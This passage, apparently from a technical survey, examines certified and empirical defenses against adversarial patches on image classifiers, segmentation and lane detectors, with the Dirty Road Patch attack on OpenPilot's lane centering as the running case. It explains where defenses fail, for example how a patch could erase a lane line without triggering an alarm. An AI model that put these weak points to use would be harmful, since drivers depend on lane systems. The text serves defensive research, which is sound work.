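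MRCert tackles the frames that have already been attacked. It has to allow for two patches, the one already in the frame and a second one within the threat model, so it combines up to four masks:

- If every pair of masks preserves the plain label, MRCert returns that label, and it issues a certificate if every combination of three masks preserves it too.
- Otherwise it looks for a single mask whose label survives any two further masks, and returns that label. The certificate requires a mask whose label survives any three.

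If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, the image and all its patched versions are certified. With 36 masks, this would require 66,711 predictions instead of 666.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover 0.5% of the image. Among the pictures on which the attack fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none, as expected from the proof. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert did so for 24.8%.

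Voting can also certify an attacked frame. An attack reduces the leading label's margin by at most 2Δ, so a clean margin of more than 4Δ stays above 2Δ after the attack, and the received frame passes the test by itself. In the MRCert experiments, voting gave this double guarantee for 12.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 15.6% for MRCert. Voting's accuracy on clean images was also about ten points lower.

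None of this stops an attacker from setting off the alarm. For some pictures, *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier defense from the same group, guarantees that a patch cannot set it off. It runs a slightly modified PatchCleanser next to a voting defense and raises an alarm when the two disagree or when PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. If both defenses can prove the same label for a clean picture, every patched version gets that label and no alarm sounds. This would be the most useful guarantee for lane centering, because the attacker could neither shift the detected lane nor switch the function off.

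The table compares these guarantees on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The underlying networks differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. Accuracy on clean images does not account for false alarms.

| Defense | What holds for every allowed patch | Accuracy on clean pictures | Pictures with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | Correct label | 44.4% | 14.0% |
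| Smoothing with a vision transformer, 37-pixel slices | Correct label | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| PatchCleanser | Correct label | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CrossCert | Correct label and no alarm | 81.8% | 39.5% |
| MRCert | Correct label with a certificate for the patched picture | 81.3% | 15.6% |
| Single-mask check | Alarm if the label is wrong | 82.5% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Alarm if the label is wrong | 82.5% | 82.0% |

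### Traffic signs and the mask that hides the answer

Objects in ImageNet photographs are usually large enough to recognize with part of them hidden, but road markings and signs often carry their meaning in a small area. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects PatchCleanser in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, using GTSRB, a dataset with 43 classes of sign. They used 2,000 of its 12,630 test pictures and two networks: a small one trained from scratch on pictures 32 pixels wide, and the standard ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, using pictures 128 pixels wide. The patch was a square covering 2.4% of the picture, and PatchCleanser used 36 masks.

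The two networks classified 97.9% and 99.2% of clean signs correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of the signs with the small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. A sign loses its certificate if even one of its 666 predictions is wrong. Masks near the border raised the small network's error rate to about 3%, while the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. With the digits hidden, 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same, and the defense certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

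Saxena and colleagues then changed the training without changing the defense. They covered parts of every training picture with two masks drawn at random from the defense's own set. Half the time, they drew one of the two from the 16 masks nearest the centre. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it still holds. The table gives their full results. The last two columns come from an actual attack, which optimized a patch for each picture at a random position.

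| Network and training | Clean signs, undefended | Clean signs, defended | Certified | Attacked signs, undefended | Attacked signs, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

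With normal training, PatchCleanser did slightly more harm than good under attack, because the network misread so many masked signs. Masked training reversed this and lowered accuracy on clean signs by at most 2.4 points. The attack was a weak test because the researchers optimized the patches against the undefended network, not the defense, but the certified figures do not depend on the attack. They also trained each network only once and used only digital patches.

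In HiCert's experiments, the single-mask check could certify 74.3% of GTSRB signs, far more than 4.8%. Detection is easier because it requires 36 correct masked predictions instead of 666. Before training on signs, the main network had also learned from images with large parts missing, which may have helped for the same reason as masked training.

### What this suggests for lane paint

None of these studies masked a lane line, so applying their sign results to lanes is an inference. Like the digits on a speed-limit sign, lane paint is a small part of the image that determines the correct answer. A normally trained lane model would probably fail under many of the masks, and PatchCleanser would then certify few frames or none, however accurate the model is on clean roads.

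Masked training might help more on lanes than on signs when the masks are small. A lane line is long, so a small mask hides only a stretch of it, and the rest of the line and the line on the other side of the lane show roughly where it runs. But the model would have to infer the hidden stretch, which works on a straight road and can fail where the lane bends behind the mask.

A lane model also returns many values instead of one label. Researchers have extended double masking to images with several labels by applying the rule to each class separately, and related certificates exist for individual pixels. Both methods require the model to give the right answer with the masks in place.

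Double masking cannot certify a model against the full Dirty Road Patch. To cover the patch at 7 m with six mask positions from top to bottom, upright masks must span the full width of OpenPilot's model input and 153 of its 256 rows. The top and bottom masks together hide the whole picture, so the proof would require the model to find the lane in a blank image. Limiting the masks to the 208 rows that show road changes little, because each mask would be 145 rows high and two of them would hide all of the road.

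Certified detection applies one mask at a time, so some road stays visible. With the 153-row mask at the bottom of the input, the nearest visible road is about 20 m ahead. To avoid false alarms, the model would have to place the lane correctly from that distance onward on every clean frame.

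## Certificates for segmented pixels

Lane segmentation labels every camera pixel, so a certificate for it has to hold for each pixel. Masking alone can't provide one because the model also has to label the pixels behind the mask, whereas a classifier can still recognize a dog when a mask hides its tail.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Hua and colleagues, 2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing, the first certificate against patches for segmentation. The method fills the hidden areas of a masked image with plausible content before segmenting it. It works with any segmentation model without retraining, so in principle it suits lane models that output pixel masks, such as SCNN. Nobody appears to have tested it on lane images.

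### Hide, fill, segment, compare

The designer first fixes the largest patch to defend against, a rectangle W′ pixels wide and H′ pixels high that may lie anywhere and contain anything. For each image, the defense then does the following:

1. It makes K copies of the image and hides a different part of each.
2. An inpainting model, a network that guesses missing picture content from its surroundings, fills the hidden parts.
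3. The segmentation model labels every pixel of each filled copy.
4. The defense compares the K labels for each pixel.

If a mask hides the whole patch, the patch can't influence that copy of the image, because the inpainting model receives only the visible pixels. The proofs hold even if the fill is wrong, as long as the inpainting model always returns the same fill for the same visible pixels. A poor fill only reduces the number of certified pixels.

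On 200 test images, Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixels for detection and 47% for recovery when they filled the holes. When they left the holes black, the figures fell to 21% and 19%, because the segmentation model treated each black area as an object in the scene. With a weaker inpainting model, they certified 32% of pixels for recovery.

### Recovery by unanimous vote

For certified recovery, the defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes K copies of the image. Each copy shows every K-th column and hides the others, so each column is visible in exactly one copy. Every pixel takes the label it receives in most copies.

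Let T be the largest number of copies that one patch can touch. A patch as wide as a column overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so T = 2. The theorem is:

if K ≥ 2T + 1 and all K copies give a pixel the same label, no allowed patch can change that pixel's label.

The patch can change at most T votes. At least K − T remain, which is at least T + 1, so the original label still has the majority. With T = 2, five copies are enough. The vote has to be unanimous because a label with four votes out of five could drop to two and lose.

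Using more copies would allow some disagreement between their predictions, but each copy shows only about 1/K of the image, and the inpainting model needs to see as much of the image as possible. Yatsura and colleagues therefore used the smallest K the theorem allows. They also tried patch-sized blocks, which spread the visible areas more evenly. A patch can touch four blocks at once, which requires nine copies. Staggering the blocks so that two of any four neighbours are visible in the same copy lowers T to three and K to seven.

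As with classifiers, a pixel certified on a received frame has the same label as in the clean original, because the two frames differ by at most one patch. Zhou and colleagues later built their classifier defense MRCert on this observation.

With five copies, however, an attacker can remove the certificate by changing a single vote. Certifying attacked frames requires allowing for two patches. The condition for N patches is K ≥ 2NT + 1, so nine copies are needed. If all nine agree on the clean frame, at least seven still agree after an attack, which proves that one more patch could not change the label. Yatsura and colleagues tried this only for a patch covering 0.1% of the image, and certified 42% of pixels.

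### Detection by agreement

Certified detection uses a covering mask set of vertical strips, each hiding the full height of the image. A pixel passes if the segmentation model gives it the same label in the original image and in every copy with a strip masked and filled in. Otherwise the defense raises an alarm for that pixel.

The theorem covers pixels that pass the check on the clean image. Whatever patch an attacker adds, such a pixel either keeps its label or fails the check. The argument is the same as for the single-mask check for classifiers, applied to each pixel. The copy whose mask hides the patch gets the same fill and the same labels as before the attack. If a pixel's label on the unmasked image has changed, it disagrees with that copy and the pixel fails the check.

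The output is the ordinary segmentation of the unmasked image, so the defense does not reduce accuracy. But a pixel that fails the check on a clean image raises a false alarm in normal driving and has no guarantee under attack, just as a speed-limit sign has no guarantee if a classifier misreads it under one mask.

### Results on everyday scenes

Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes, and on COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171. They used 2,000 and 1,000 validation images. The table gives their ADE20K results for BEiT-B, a vision transformer. Its measures are:

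- Certified pixels: the share of each image that is both certified and correctly labelled.
- Overlap (mIoU): for each class, the area where prediction and truth coincide divided by the area that either one covers, averaged over classes.
- Certified recall: the share of a class's true pixels that the model labels correctly with a certificate, averaged over classes. "Large" classes fill more than 20% of the images they appear in, on average.
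- False alarms: the share of correctly labelled pixels that fail the check on clean images.

| Guarantee and patch size | Masks | Overlap | Certified pixels | Certified recall, large classes | Certified recall, all classes | False alarms (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, 1% | Columns | 53% | 64% | 57% | 33% | 20% |
| Detection, 1% | Rows | 53% | 58% | 50% | 27% | 25% |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Columns | 25% | 46% | 41% | 13% | – |
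| Recovery, 0.5% | Staggered blocks | 20% | 39% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Blocks | 19% | 34% | 24% | 6% | – |
| Recovery, 0.5% | Rows | 16% | 32% | 17% | 5% | – |

The published summary rounds the two best results to 63% and 46%. The first version of the paper used a different segmentation model and reported 64% and 48%.

Recovery halves the overlap even when nobody attacks, because the output comes from copies that each show only a fifth of the image. Detection leaves the output unchanged but raises a false alarm on one in five correct pixels. At that rate, almost every frame from a clean road would contain flagged pixels, so a car would need another rule to decide which ones matter. Yatsura's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient Black-Box Robustness Evaluation and Certifying Robustness against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2024), reports that the false alarm rate per pixel rises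 from about 20% for a 0.5% patch to about 35% for a 5% patch.

None of these tests used driving footage. Yatsura and colleagues did not evaluate the method on Cityscapes, the usual benchmark of street scenes, so it has no certified figures for driving classes. They name road as an example of a large class, but neither of their lists of large classes includes it. Even a Cityscapes result would provide little evidence about lanes, because that benchmark counts painted markings as part of the road.

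Nobody appears to have published another certificate against patches for segmentation since then. Work on patch certificates has continued mostly in classification:

- *PatchDEMUX* (2025) covers classifiers that give one image several labels.
- Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, use masks that cover every patch position several times, and report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's.

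Certified segmentation exists for a different threat, faint noise spread over the whole image. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans them with an image-generating model and labels each pixel by a vote among the copies. The guarantee holds up to a limit on the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. At the largest limit tested, 0.67, the best model labelled 47% of Cityscapes pixels correctly and abstained on 53%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, lightening four pixels by 0.2 exceeds that limit, so the guarantee is useless against a patch. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes networks that certify against such noise fast enough for real-time use, though less accurately than the best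 noise-voting methods.

### Fitting the masks around a road patch

Recovery with column masks needs five columns, each as wide as the patch, so with equal columns the patch can fill at most a fifth of the frame's width. The Dirty Road Patch is 5.4 m wide and fills 60% of the width of the EON dashcam's frame when it begins 7 m ahead. It fills less than a fifth only beyond about 21 m. Uneven columns could raise the limit toward a third of the width, which the patch fills at about 13 m, but the two outermost columns would then be very narrow, and the masked copies that show them would contain almost no picture. In OpenPilot's narrower model input, the patch fills a fifth of the width at 48 m.

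Column masks could therefore not have certified recovery in any frame of the attacks by Sato and colleagues, which began at 7 m.

A 1 m square patch stays within a fifth of the frame's width until it is about 4 m away, but one 1.8 m strip of the Dirty Road Patch already fills a fifth at 7 m, just as the attack begins. Under the formula for several patches, the version with eight separate strips would need 33 copies, each with its own visible column as wide as a strip. At 7 m the frame has room for only five such columns. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that sparsely distributed patches make certification harder.

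Detection needs only one mask that hides the patch, so it remains possible at closer range. Using more masks makes each one smaller, but never smaller than the patch. The table shows how much of the EON's frame each mask would hide if the defense used three.

| Distance to near edge | Patch width, share of frame | Patch height, share of frame | Hidden by each column mask | Hidden by each row mask |
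|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 20% | 4% | 47% | 36% |
| 7 m | 60% | 15% | 74% | 43% |
| 5 m | 84% | 22% | 90% | 48% |
| 4 m | 100% | 29% | 100% | 52% |
| 2.5 m | 100% | 47% | 100% | 64% |

Column masks stop working once the patch is wider than the frame, which happens at a distance of about 4.2 m. At 45 mph, the car reaches that distance about three frames after the attack starts, with most of the attack still to come.

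Even at 7 m, the column masks hide most of the lane. With the car centered in a 3.6 m lane, the central mask hides both lane lines from about 4 m ahead to the horizon. A mask on one side leaves only the nearest 6 m of the opposite line visible. The inpainting model would have to draw the rest of the road from those 6 m, which don't show whether the road bends farther ahead.

Row masks suit a road patch better because the patch looks wide and flat in the image. In the ADE20K tests, by contrast, columns beat rows throughout. Yatsura and colleagues attribute this advantage to the horizon in most pictures, since a visible column then crosses most of the background. Patch shape can matter just as much. They found that voting over column slices, which works well against square patches on the small CIFAR-10 images, certifies almost nothing against a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high.

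For recovery, five row masks work for the Dirty Road Patch from 7 m until its near edge is about 5.5 m away, a span of less than two frames. But two of the five bands lie entirely above the horizon, so the copies that show only those bands contain only sky. Because the vote has to be unanimous, the inpainting model would have to reconstruct the lane from sky alone.

A designer who assumes patches always lie on the road could leave the sky visible in every copy and divide only the road into bands. The bands would be so narrow that the patch would fit in one only beyond about 10 m. One copy would show only the sky and the strip of road between 2.5 and 3.2 m ahead.

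Row masks are more promising for detection. With three masks and the patch at 7 m, one mask hides only sky and does no harm. Another hides everything near the car and leaves the road beyond about 19 m, where a good model might still find the lines and extend them toward the car. The mask over the horizon is the most troublesome because it leaves only the lane lines within about 6 m. On a curve, the filled copy would probably differ from the real road and trigger an alarm on a clean frame.

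### Why thin lane lines suffer

Certificates protect large areas better than small ones. In the ADE20K detection test, the certificate preserved about four fifths of the recall for large classes but only half of the average recall over all classes. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a patch can completely cover a small object, so that even a human could not segment it.

Two solid lane lines, each 15 cm wide and 1.8 m to either side of the EON, fill slightly less than 2% of its frame, so a segmentation that erased both would still label 98% of pixels correctly. The parts of the lines beyond 20 m, which show where the road is going, together contain fewer than 400 pixels, or 0.04% of the frame.

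Certified pixel scores can hide the same failure. For comparison with their own method, Yatsura and colleagues applied Levine and Feizi's narrow column slices to segmentation and left the hidden pixels black. The segmentation model usually labelled the black areas as wall, so the vote labelled most images as one large wall. ADE20K contains so many walls that 28% of pixels still counted as certified and correct, although the overlap was only 0.42%. A method applied to road images could similarly certify nearly all the asphalt but none of the lane markings.

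Certified recall for the lane class alone would reveal this, but it counts only the lane pixels that a patch can't remove and does not limit the lane pixels that a patch might add. Yatsura and colleagues could not derive useful bounds on overlap or precision because an uncertified pixel may take any label. Ruling out the false bend that the Dirty Road Patch creates requires certificates for both the paint and the asphalt where the bend could appear.

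Whether a pixel belongs to a lane line also depends heavily on what surrounds it. A white streak may be paint, a scratch or a stain, and a model often distinguishes them by whether the streak lines up with more paint farther along. Masks remove that context, and the inpainting model has to restore it. Yatsura and colleagues used ZITS, which was trained on general photographs of places, without special training on road markings. Where a mask covers part of a dashed line, ZITS could plausibly fill the hole with a dash or with bare asphalt. It could also extend a crack or a tar seam into something that looks like a line. Any of these errors would leave the affected pixels uncertified.

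Errors that erase lines are the more dangerous kind for detection. Suppose the inpainting model replaces a stretch of lane line with asphalt under one mask. An attacker could place a patch under that mask and design it to make the segmentation model miss the line in the unmasked image and all the other copies. The segmentations would then all agree, and the line would disappear without triggering an alarm. Fine-tuning the inpainting model on road scenes would be an obvious remedy, and the proofs would still hold, but nobody has reported trying it.

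## Certificates for lane curves and row positions

A car steers by where the lane lies and how it bends, so it can tolerate small errors along a line as long as none of them grows large. A guarantee for steering can therefore be a distance in metres instead of a set of fixed pixel labels. Let c(d; x) be the sideways position of the lane centre at distance d ahead, as the lane system computes it from image x. A lane-position certificate is a proof that

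|c(d; x′) − c(d; x)| ≤ δ for every x′ in A(x),

where A(x) is the set of images the attacker can make from the clean image x. The designer would choose several distances, such as 10, 20 and 30 m, and set δ well below the 0.735 m that takes a car to the line of a highway lane. For certified detection, the output may also move further than δ if an alarm sounds.

As with classifiers, the clean output may be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, points out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the system runs. Engineers would instead have to measure the lane system's error on clean roads beforehand and add it to the bound.

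### The nearest published guarantees

Nobody appears to have published a lane detector with a certificate of this kind. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveys 17 certified patch defenses, of which two protect object detectors, one protects segmentation and the rest protect classifiers. The survey lists guarantees for a complete driving system as an open problem.

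The closest guarantee on a driving output concerns weather. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They used bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer to compute a range that must contain the output. The car could drift 0.668 m before leaving its lane, and they converted this distance into a tolerable steering error. On one road, full-strength fog changed the steering of a network trained only in clear weather by 69% of that tolerance, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Bounding the error over all fog strengths showed that the worst case was at 41% of full strength, where the error reached 101% of the tolerance.

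This calculation works because a single number describes the fog's strength. A patch lets the attacker set thousands of pixels independently, so the computed ranges would probably become too wide to be useful. The only patch defense in the 2023 survey that relies on bound propagation doesn't scale to ImageNet-sized pictures. Ghalan and colleagues also found that limiting the error in the worst single frame rejected networks that drove cleanly, so they limited the average error along the road instead. A fixed δ for every frame is similarly stricter than a car needs.

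*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) uses "certificate" differently. Its lane system sends its proposed lines and the camera image to a small monitor, which checks that the lines are parallel, properly spaced and matched by markings in the image. The monitor caught several of OpenPilot's lane errors in recorded drives, but the paper does not prove anything about patches.

Theorems developed for other tasks still apply to lane positions. The bounds below use them, but nobody appears to have tested these bounds on road footage.

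### The median of several row estimates

A row-anchor detector divides each image row into narrow cells and picks the cell that contains the line. The voting certificates for classifiers apply to each row directly, but they work poorly because close estimates can split the vote. Estimates from nine copies of the image may lie within a few pixels of one another but fall in nine different cells, so no cell gets more votes than the others. Because the cells are ordered, the defense can instead sort the estimates and take the median.

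Suppose K copies of the image, with K odd, each show a different part of the road and each yield an estimate of the line's position in one row. Sort the clean estimates as p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(K). The median is p(m), where m = (K + 1)/2. If a patch can touch at most T copies, and T is less than half of K, then under any attack

p(m − T) ≤ median ≤ p(m + T).

At least m + T of the clean estimates lie at or below p(m + T). The attacker can move at most T of them, so at least m remain, which keeps the median at or below that value. The same argument gives a lower bound. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, prove this rule for models whose training data an attacker has altered. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (2019) proposes the median for a threat closer to a patch, in which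 the attacker controls some of the input features.

A 1 m square patch that begins 7 m ahead is about 20 rows high in OpenPilot's model input. The input shows 208 rows of road, which make nine bands of about 23 rows. The patch can touch at most two bands, so K = 9 and T = 2. Suppose the nine copies, each showing one band, place the left lane line at these pixel columns in the row where the road is 20 m ahead:

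148, 150, 151, 152, **153**, 154, 156, 158, 171

The median is 153, and an attack on two copies can only move it between 151 and 156. One pixel is 2.2 cm of road at that distance, so the line moves by at most 7 cm. If the attacker changes the two lowest estimates to 400, the median becomes 156, but the mean rises from 155 to 211, which is 1.2 m to the right. If the left line can move by at most a and the right line by at most b, the lane centre can move by at most (a + b)/2.

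The bound can be tighter because a patch touches neighbouring bands. *PatchGuard* (2020), a voting defense for classifiers, gives an example with eleven local predictions, where every third one is wrong, leaving eight right. An attacker who could corrupt any three would leave five right and six wrong. But a patch corrupts three neighbouring predictions, one of which is always wrong already, so it leaves six right and five wrong, and the majority is still right.

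Checking each row separately can also make the bound too loose, because the worst shifts in different rows may require different patches. For networks that locate key points on an object, *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) addresses the same problem by verifying all the points jointly.

The median is bounded only if the patch misses most of the copies. With nine bands, a single 1.8 by 7.2 m strip of the Dirty Road Patch can touch five at 7 m, and the full patch can touch seven, so there is no bound in either case. Even against the small square, each copy shows only 23 rows, and the model usually has to predict the line's position in a row it can't see, so the clean estimates might be much more scattered than in the example.

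*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applied median estimates to object detection by running a detector on many noisy copies of a picture and taking the median of each box coordinate. Its guarantee covers faint changes spread over the whole picture, but a patch exceeds its limits. According to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on more robust detectors, the method used 2,000 runs for one smoothed detection.

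Chiang and colleagues had to sort and group the boxes before taking medians, because a detector may return them in a different order or number for each copy. Lane models would present the same difficulty, since a model may find three lines in one copy and four in another. If it mistakes the neighbouring lane's left line for the car's own, the estimate is wrong by a whole lane width.

### The agreement bound

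Certified detection requires only one masked copy of the frame in which the patch is hidden, and it works for any lane model that outputs positions. The defense computes the lane centre from the received frame and from a copy under each mask in a covering mask set. It raises an alarm if any masked result differs from the unmasked one by more than δ.

Suppose no alarm sounds. One mask, m*, hides the patch completely, so the lane centre under m* is the same as it would be on the clean road under that mask. Let ε be the largest error that any masked estimate makes on the clean road. Then

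error of the output ≤ (output − estimate under m*) + (estimate under m* − true centre) ≤ δ + ε,

where each bracket stands for a distance without its sign. If δ is 0.2 m and ε is 0.1 m, an attacker who stays undetected can shift the lane centre by at most 0.3 m from the truth. The same check with an exact match in place of δ is the single-mask check for classifiers.

A small δ tightens the bound but can cause false alarms on clean frames. Let ε₀ be the error of the unmasked output on a clean road. The masked and unmasked estimates can differ by as much as ε₀ + ε without an attack, so δ must be at least that large to rule out false alarms. At that minimum, the bound is ε₀ + 2ε. With both errors at 0.1 m the bound is 0.3 m, but if ε rises to 0.5 m it is 1.1 m, which is enough to take a car out of its lane.

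The guarantee depends mainly on ε, which depends on how much of the lane the masks hide. A mask that covers a 1 m square patch hides only a short stretch of one line, so a model trained with such masks might keep ε small.

Hiding the Dirty Road Patch, by contrast, can leave the model only the road beyond about 41 m. The model must then extrapolate the lane back to the road just ahead of the car, which magnifies small errors. A quadratic curve can stay within 0.1 m of the true lane between 41 and 100 m, little more than one pixel at that range, and still be 0.5 m off at 20 m and 0.7 m off at 10 m. These figures come from Chebyshev polynomials, the polynomials that grow fastest outside an interval where their size is limited.

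An attacker can exploit a large ε just as they can exploit a classifier's misreading of a speed-limit sign under one mask. If the model fills in a masked bend with a straight lane, a patch under that mask might make all the other estimates straight too, without triggering an alarm.

### One bad stretch in a fitted curve

OpenPilot's 2019 software fits lane curves by least squares to 192 points spaced a metre apart. If a patch shifts only the points between 7 and 43 m, all by 1 m to the right, an unweighted cubic fit moves right by about 0.9 m at the front of the car, 0.6 m at 25 m and 0.3 m at 60 m, although the points at the front of the car and at 60 m are correct. These errors grow in proportion to the shift, so least squares puts no limit on how far a patch can move the curve.

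Robust fitting methods ignore points that are inconsistent with the rest. One common method, RANSAC, searches for the curve that passes close to the most points. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that such methods are designed for random errors and may not catch points that an attacker has designed to look harmless.

The type of curve fitted affects how far a patch can shift a robust lane fit. In one worked example, the patch controls 37 of the 192 lane points, those from 7 to 43 m ahead, and the fit accepts any point within 0.1 m of the curve. The true lane passes through the other 155 points. But a false curve can stay within 0.1 m of the 118 points beyond 73 m, and the attacker can place the 37 controlled points exactly on it. Both curves then match 155 points, so the number of matching points doesn't distinguish them. At 7 m ahead of the car, the false curve can be up to 3.3 m from the true lane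 if it is a cubic, 0.8 m if it is a quadratic, and 0.2 m if it is a straight line. A lower-degree curve gives a much better guarantee but follows bends less well.

Even that calculation assumes that the patch affects only the points on its own stretch of road, which isn't guaranteed when a network computes every point from the whole image. When Sato and Chen placed 3.6 by 36 m patches in front of the row-anchor model UltraFast, the share of line positions within 20 pixels of the truth fell from 87% to 36%, and a robust fit can't recover a lane when most of its points are wrong.

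Treating the curve fit as part of the model is simpler. The defense would fit a separate curve for each masked copy, read off the lane centre at the chosen distances, and apply the median or agreement bound to those values. The proofs then hold for any fitting method, and any extrapolation error becomes part of ε.

### Choosing among candidate lines

Line-anchor models such as LaneATT also score each candidate line. An attacker can make the model drop the correct candidate, score a wrong one higher, or shift the correct one sideways. Existing certificates address the first two threats separately.

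*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) protects object detectors against patches that make objects disappear. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture and runs the detector separately on each side of every line, 120 parts in all. A part that excludes the patch can still show all or some of the object. The defense discards a box found in a part only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. Suppose a box found in a patch-free part covers exactly half of a car. Whatever the attacker does, either that box stays in the output or a box from the full picture covers at least 30% of the car.

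This guarantee doesn't require the designer to know the patch's size, which would help with a road patch that grows in the image as the car approaches. But the share of objects that can be certified depends heavily on where the patch lies. Against a patch covering 1% of the image, one detector certified 58.9% of objects on the VOC test set when the patch was far from the object, but 18.0% when it could overlap the object, as a road patch covering lane lines does.

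ObjectSeeker's guarantee is also weak for steering. By default, a box that covers any small part of the object satisfies it, but a short piece of a lane line doesn't show where the lane goes. ObjectSeeker also keeps every box from the unmasked image, so an attacker can add false ones. A lane version could prove that the true line is still detected even if a false line is detected next to it.

Top-k certificates prove that the right answer stays among the k highest-scoring ones. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CostCert, which counts how many votes an attacker needs to push the right answer out of the top k. Suppose nine of 17 copies vote for the right candidate, four vote for each of two rivals, and a patch can change three votes. The right candidate can drop to six votes, and either rival could then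 reach seven, so a method that compares one rival at a time guarantees only a place in the top three. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes, so CostCert can guarantee a place in the top two.

In experiments with patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert retained certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard's fell to zero. Zhou and colleagues point out that masking defenses such as PatchCleanser can't give top-k guarantees, because their proofs require every masked copy to be classified with the true label.

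Certifying that a lane candidate ranks in the top two helps only if the two lines lie within δ of each other or if something else, such as a map or another sensor, can choose between them. The certificate covers only the candidate's rank, so the model's predicted sideways shift remains open to attack and needs its own median or agreement bound.

### Memory between frames

All these certificates treat each image separately, but OpenPilot's 2019 lane model also uses 512 numbers that it computed from the previous frame. If the patch was visible in that frame, it may have affected those numbers, and no mask on the current frame can undo that. The estimate under m* then differs from the one on the clean road, so the agreement bound fails. The median bound also fails, because the same 512 numbers enter every copy.

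The designer could reset the memory to fixed values before each frame. The proofs would hold again, but the model would lose the information that steadies its output and helps it infer the hidden parts of the lane, so ε would probably rise.

Another option is to keep a separate memory for each mask and update it only from frames with that mask applied. This works only if the same mask hides the patch in every frame, but the patch moves down the image as the car approaches. The masks would have to move through the image with the road, which requires a reliable measurement of the car's motion. Without that, the defense would need a memory for every possible sequence of masks, or about 387 million memories for three masks and the 18 frames of a typical successful attack.

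Averaging the lane positions across frames outside the network is a safer way to steady the output. If every frame's lane centre is within δ + ε of the truth, any weighted average of them is too, provided the software first corrects each position for the car's movement since that frame.

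## Detectors that look for patches in the image

Patch detectors try to find a patch by its appearance, and most then black out, smooth or repaint that region before the main model receives the image. A detector that finds the patch needs only one mask, whereas a certified defense has to mask every place where a patch could lie. For a patch as large as the Dirty Road Patch, that means masking most of the road. These detectors are all empirical defenses, and most of their tests put patches on pedestrians rather than on roads.

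### Altering the whole image

The simplest empirical defenses don't look for a patch at all. They alter every pixel in the hope of destroying the attacker's pattern. Sato and colleagues tried five of them on OpenPilot:

- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail
- bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer brightness levels
- added random noise
- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours
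- an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images, which redraws the picture

Each method was tested at several strengths, measuring how often the car left its lane with the patch on the road and how often it kept its lane without one. Every method weakened the attack at some strength, but the car then also left its lane on clean roads. At the strengths where the car always kept its lane on clean roads, the attack still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time.

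Sato and colleagues suggest that these methods suit faint digital changes that people can't see, whereas a road patch is plainly visible. The attackers also blur the pattern while they optimize it, so that it survives printing and an imperfect camera. Mild blurring or compression therefore probably has little effect on it.

### What gives a patch away

A road patch is hard to detect when it differs little from the road surface. With its limits on colour and area, the Dirty Road Patch differs from the road by at most about a fifth of the full brightness range. The average change over the patch is between 1.8% and 7.1% of that range, depending on how faint the attackers make it. Sato and colleagues note that some real road stains are stronger than the attack's most visible pattern.

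**Sharp local changes.** Local gradients smoothing (LGS) computes the brightness difference between neighbouring pixels, scales it to between 0 and 1, and keeps it only in small blocks where the average exceeds a threshold. If g is the result and x the original pixel value, the new value is x·(1 − λg), where λ sets the strength. Busy areas fade toward black and smooth areas stay unchanged. On a road, lane paint has the sharpest edges because attackers keep the pattern darker than the paint. A dense pattern can still have a higher average within a block than one clean paint edge, but a threshold low enough to catch a faint pattern may also fade the lane lines.

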